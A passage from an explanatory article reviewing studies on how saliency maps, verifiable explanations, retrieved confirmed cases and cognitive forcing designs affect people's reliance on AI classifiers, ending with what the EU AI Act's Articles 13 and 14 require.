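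People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works, even though the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Among those with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed.

Baer and colleagues chose curves instead of photographs so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. This helps isolate the effect of the explanation, but users of image classifiers may get more out of a map because they recognise what it highlights. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a faithful map of a flawed classifier.

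### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the output, whether or not they show how the AI reasoned. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation in this sense, because checking a route is much easier than finding one.

They also argue that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify. If so, better explanations often won't solve the problem, because the user would have to redo most of the work to check the answer.

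Fok and Weld also distinguish grading reliance by outcome, where accepting a wrong output is always a mistake, from grading it by strategy, where the test is whether relying on the AI was reasonable given what the user could know at the time. If a user can't check anything and the classifier is right far more often than they are, accepting its output is a good strategy, even when it leads to an error. Counts of overreliance, including most of those in the experiments above, are based on outcomes.

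*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to make an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray easier to verify. Physicians saw the diagnosis alongside four other X-rays that doctors had already confirmed as cases of that condition, so they could judge whether the new X-ray looked like the others.

The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options. Each physician saw three X-rays with each kind of support, and the AI was right in two thirds of the cases. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

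| Support | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, accuracy was highest with the confirmed cases, at 5 points above the diagnosis alone, but each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. When the AI was wrong, the confirmed cases made no difference. Solomon and colleagues describe 70% as the method's overall accuracy, but that is roughly its accuracy when the AI was right. Weighting the two columns gives about 55% overall, compared with 52% for both the diagnosis alone and the diagnosis with a map.

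So this form of checking may have reduced underreliance, but there is no sign that it reduced overreliance. One possible reason is that all four examples showed the condition the AI had named. A physician could see that the new X-ray looked somewhat like them, but could not see whether it looked more like a different condition. Nguyen and colleagues' lay participants had the same difficulty with dog breeds. Also showing confirmed cases of the second most likely diagnosis might help.

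Physicians did about as well with wrong AI diagnoses as without AI (last column). Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians fell back on their own expertise in these cases. But these X-rays were hard, and physicians without AI were wrong on them three quarters of the time. Many could have swapped their own wrong answer for the AI's without any change in accuracy, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that the wrong diagnoses did no harm.

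### Answering before seeing the output

Another approach changes when people see the explanation but not the explanation itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI and act on that. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's quick judgement.

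In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons for them, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion and the explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence. For others, the researchers used one of three forcing designs:

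- People gave their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so Buçinca and colleagues combined them. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
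|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals the AI got wrong. But people would still have done much better on those meals without the AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, we can infer from the figures that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67% with a forcing design. People using a forcing design caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Forcing designs would therefore be worthwhile mainly where following a wrong output does more harm than overriding a right one, as when a classifier misses a tumour.

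Users minded the forcing designs less than the paper's summary suggests. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Across all the designs, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily end up with the one that leads to the most overreliance.

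The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy mental effort, forcing raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11% for the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

This experiment did not use saliency maps, but answering first may help with other explanations too, as it seemed to in the house price experiments.

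No intervention works in every setting. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven, negative effects in five, and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so there is little evidence about how the interventions affect experts.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. It doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, such as an army's classifier for radar images of tanks. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

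Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and what is known to affect its accuracy. Where applicable, they must also describe the features that help to explain an output.

Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much.

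Neither article requires a saliency map or any other type of explanation. A map could count as one of the tools for interpreting an output, but it would not satisfy Article 13 by itself, because it doesn't show how accurate the system is or when it fails. An unfaithful map could work against the article's purpose by leading deployers to misinterpret the output.

A saliency map is also weak evidence of compliance with the part of Article 14 on automation bias, since heatmaps did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from a biased model. A provider could give stronger evidence by showing intended users a mix of right and wrong outputs and reporting how many of each they accept.
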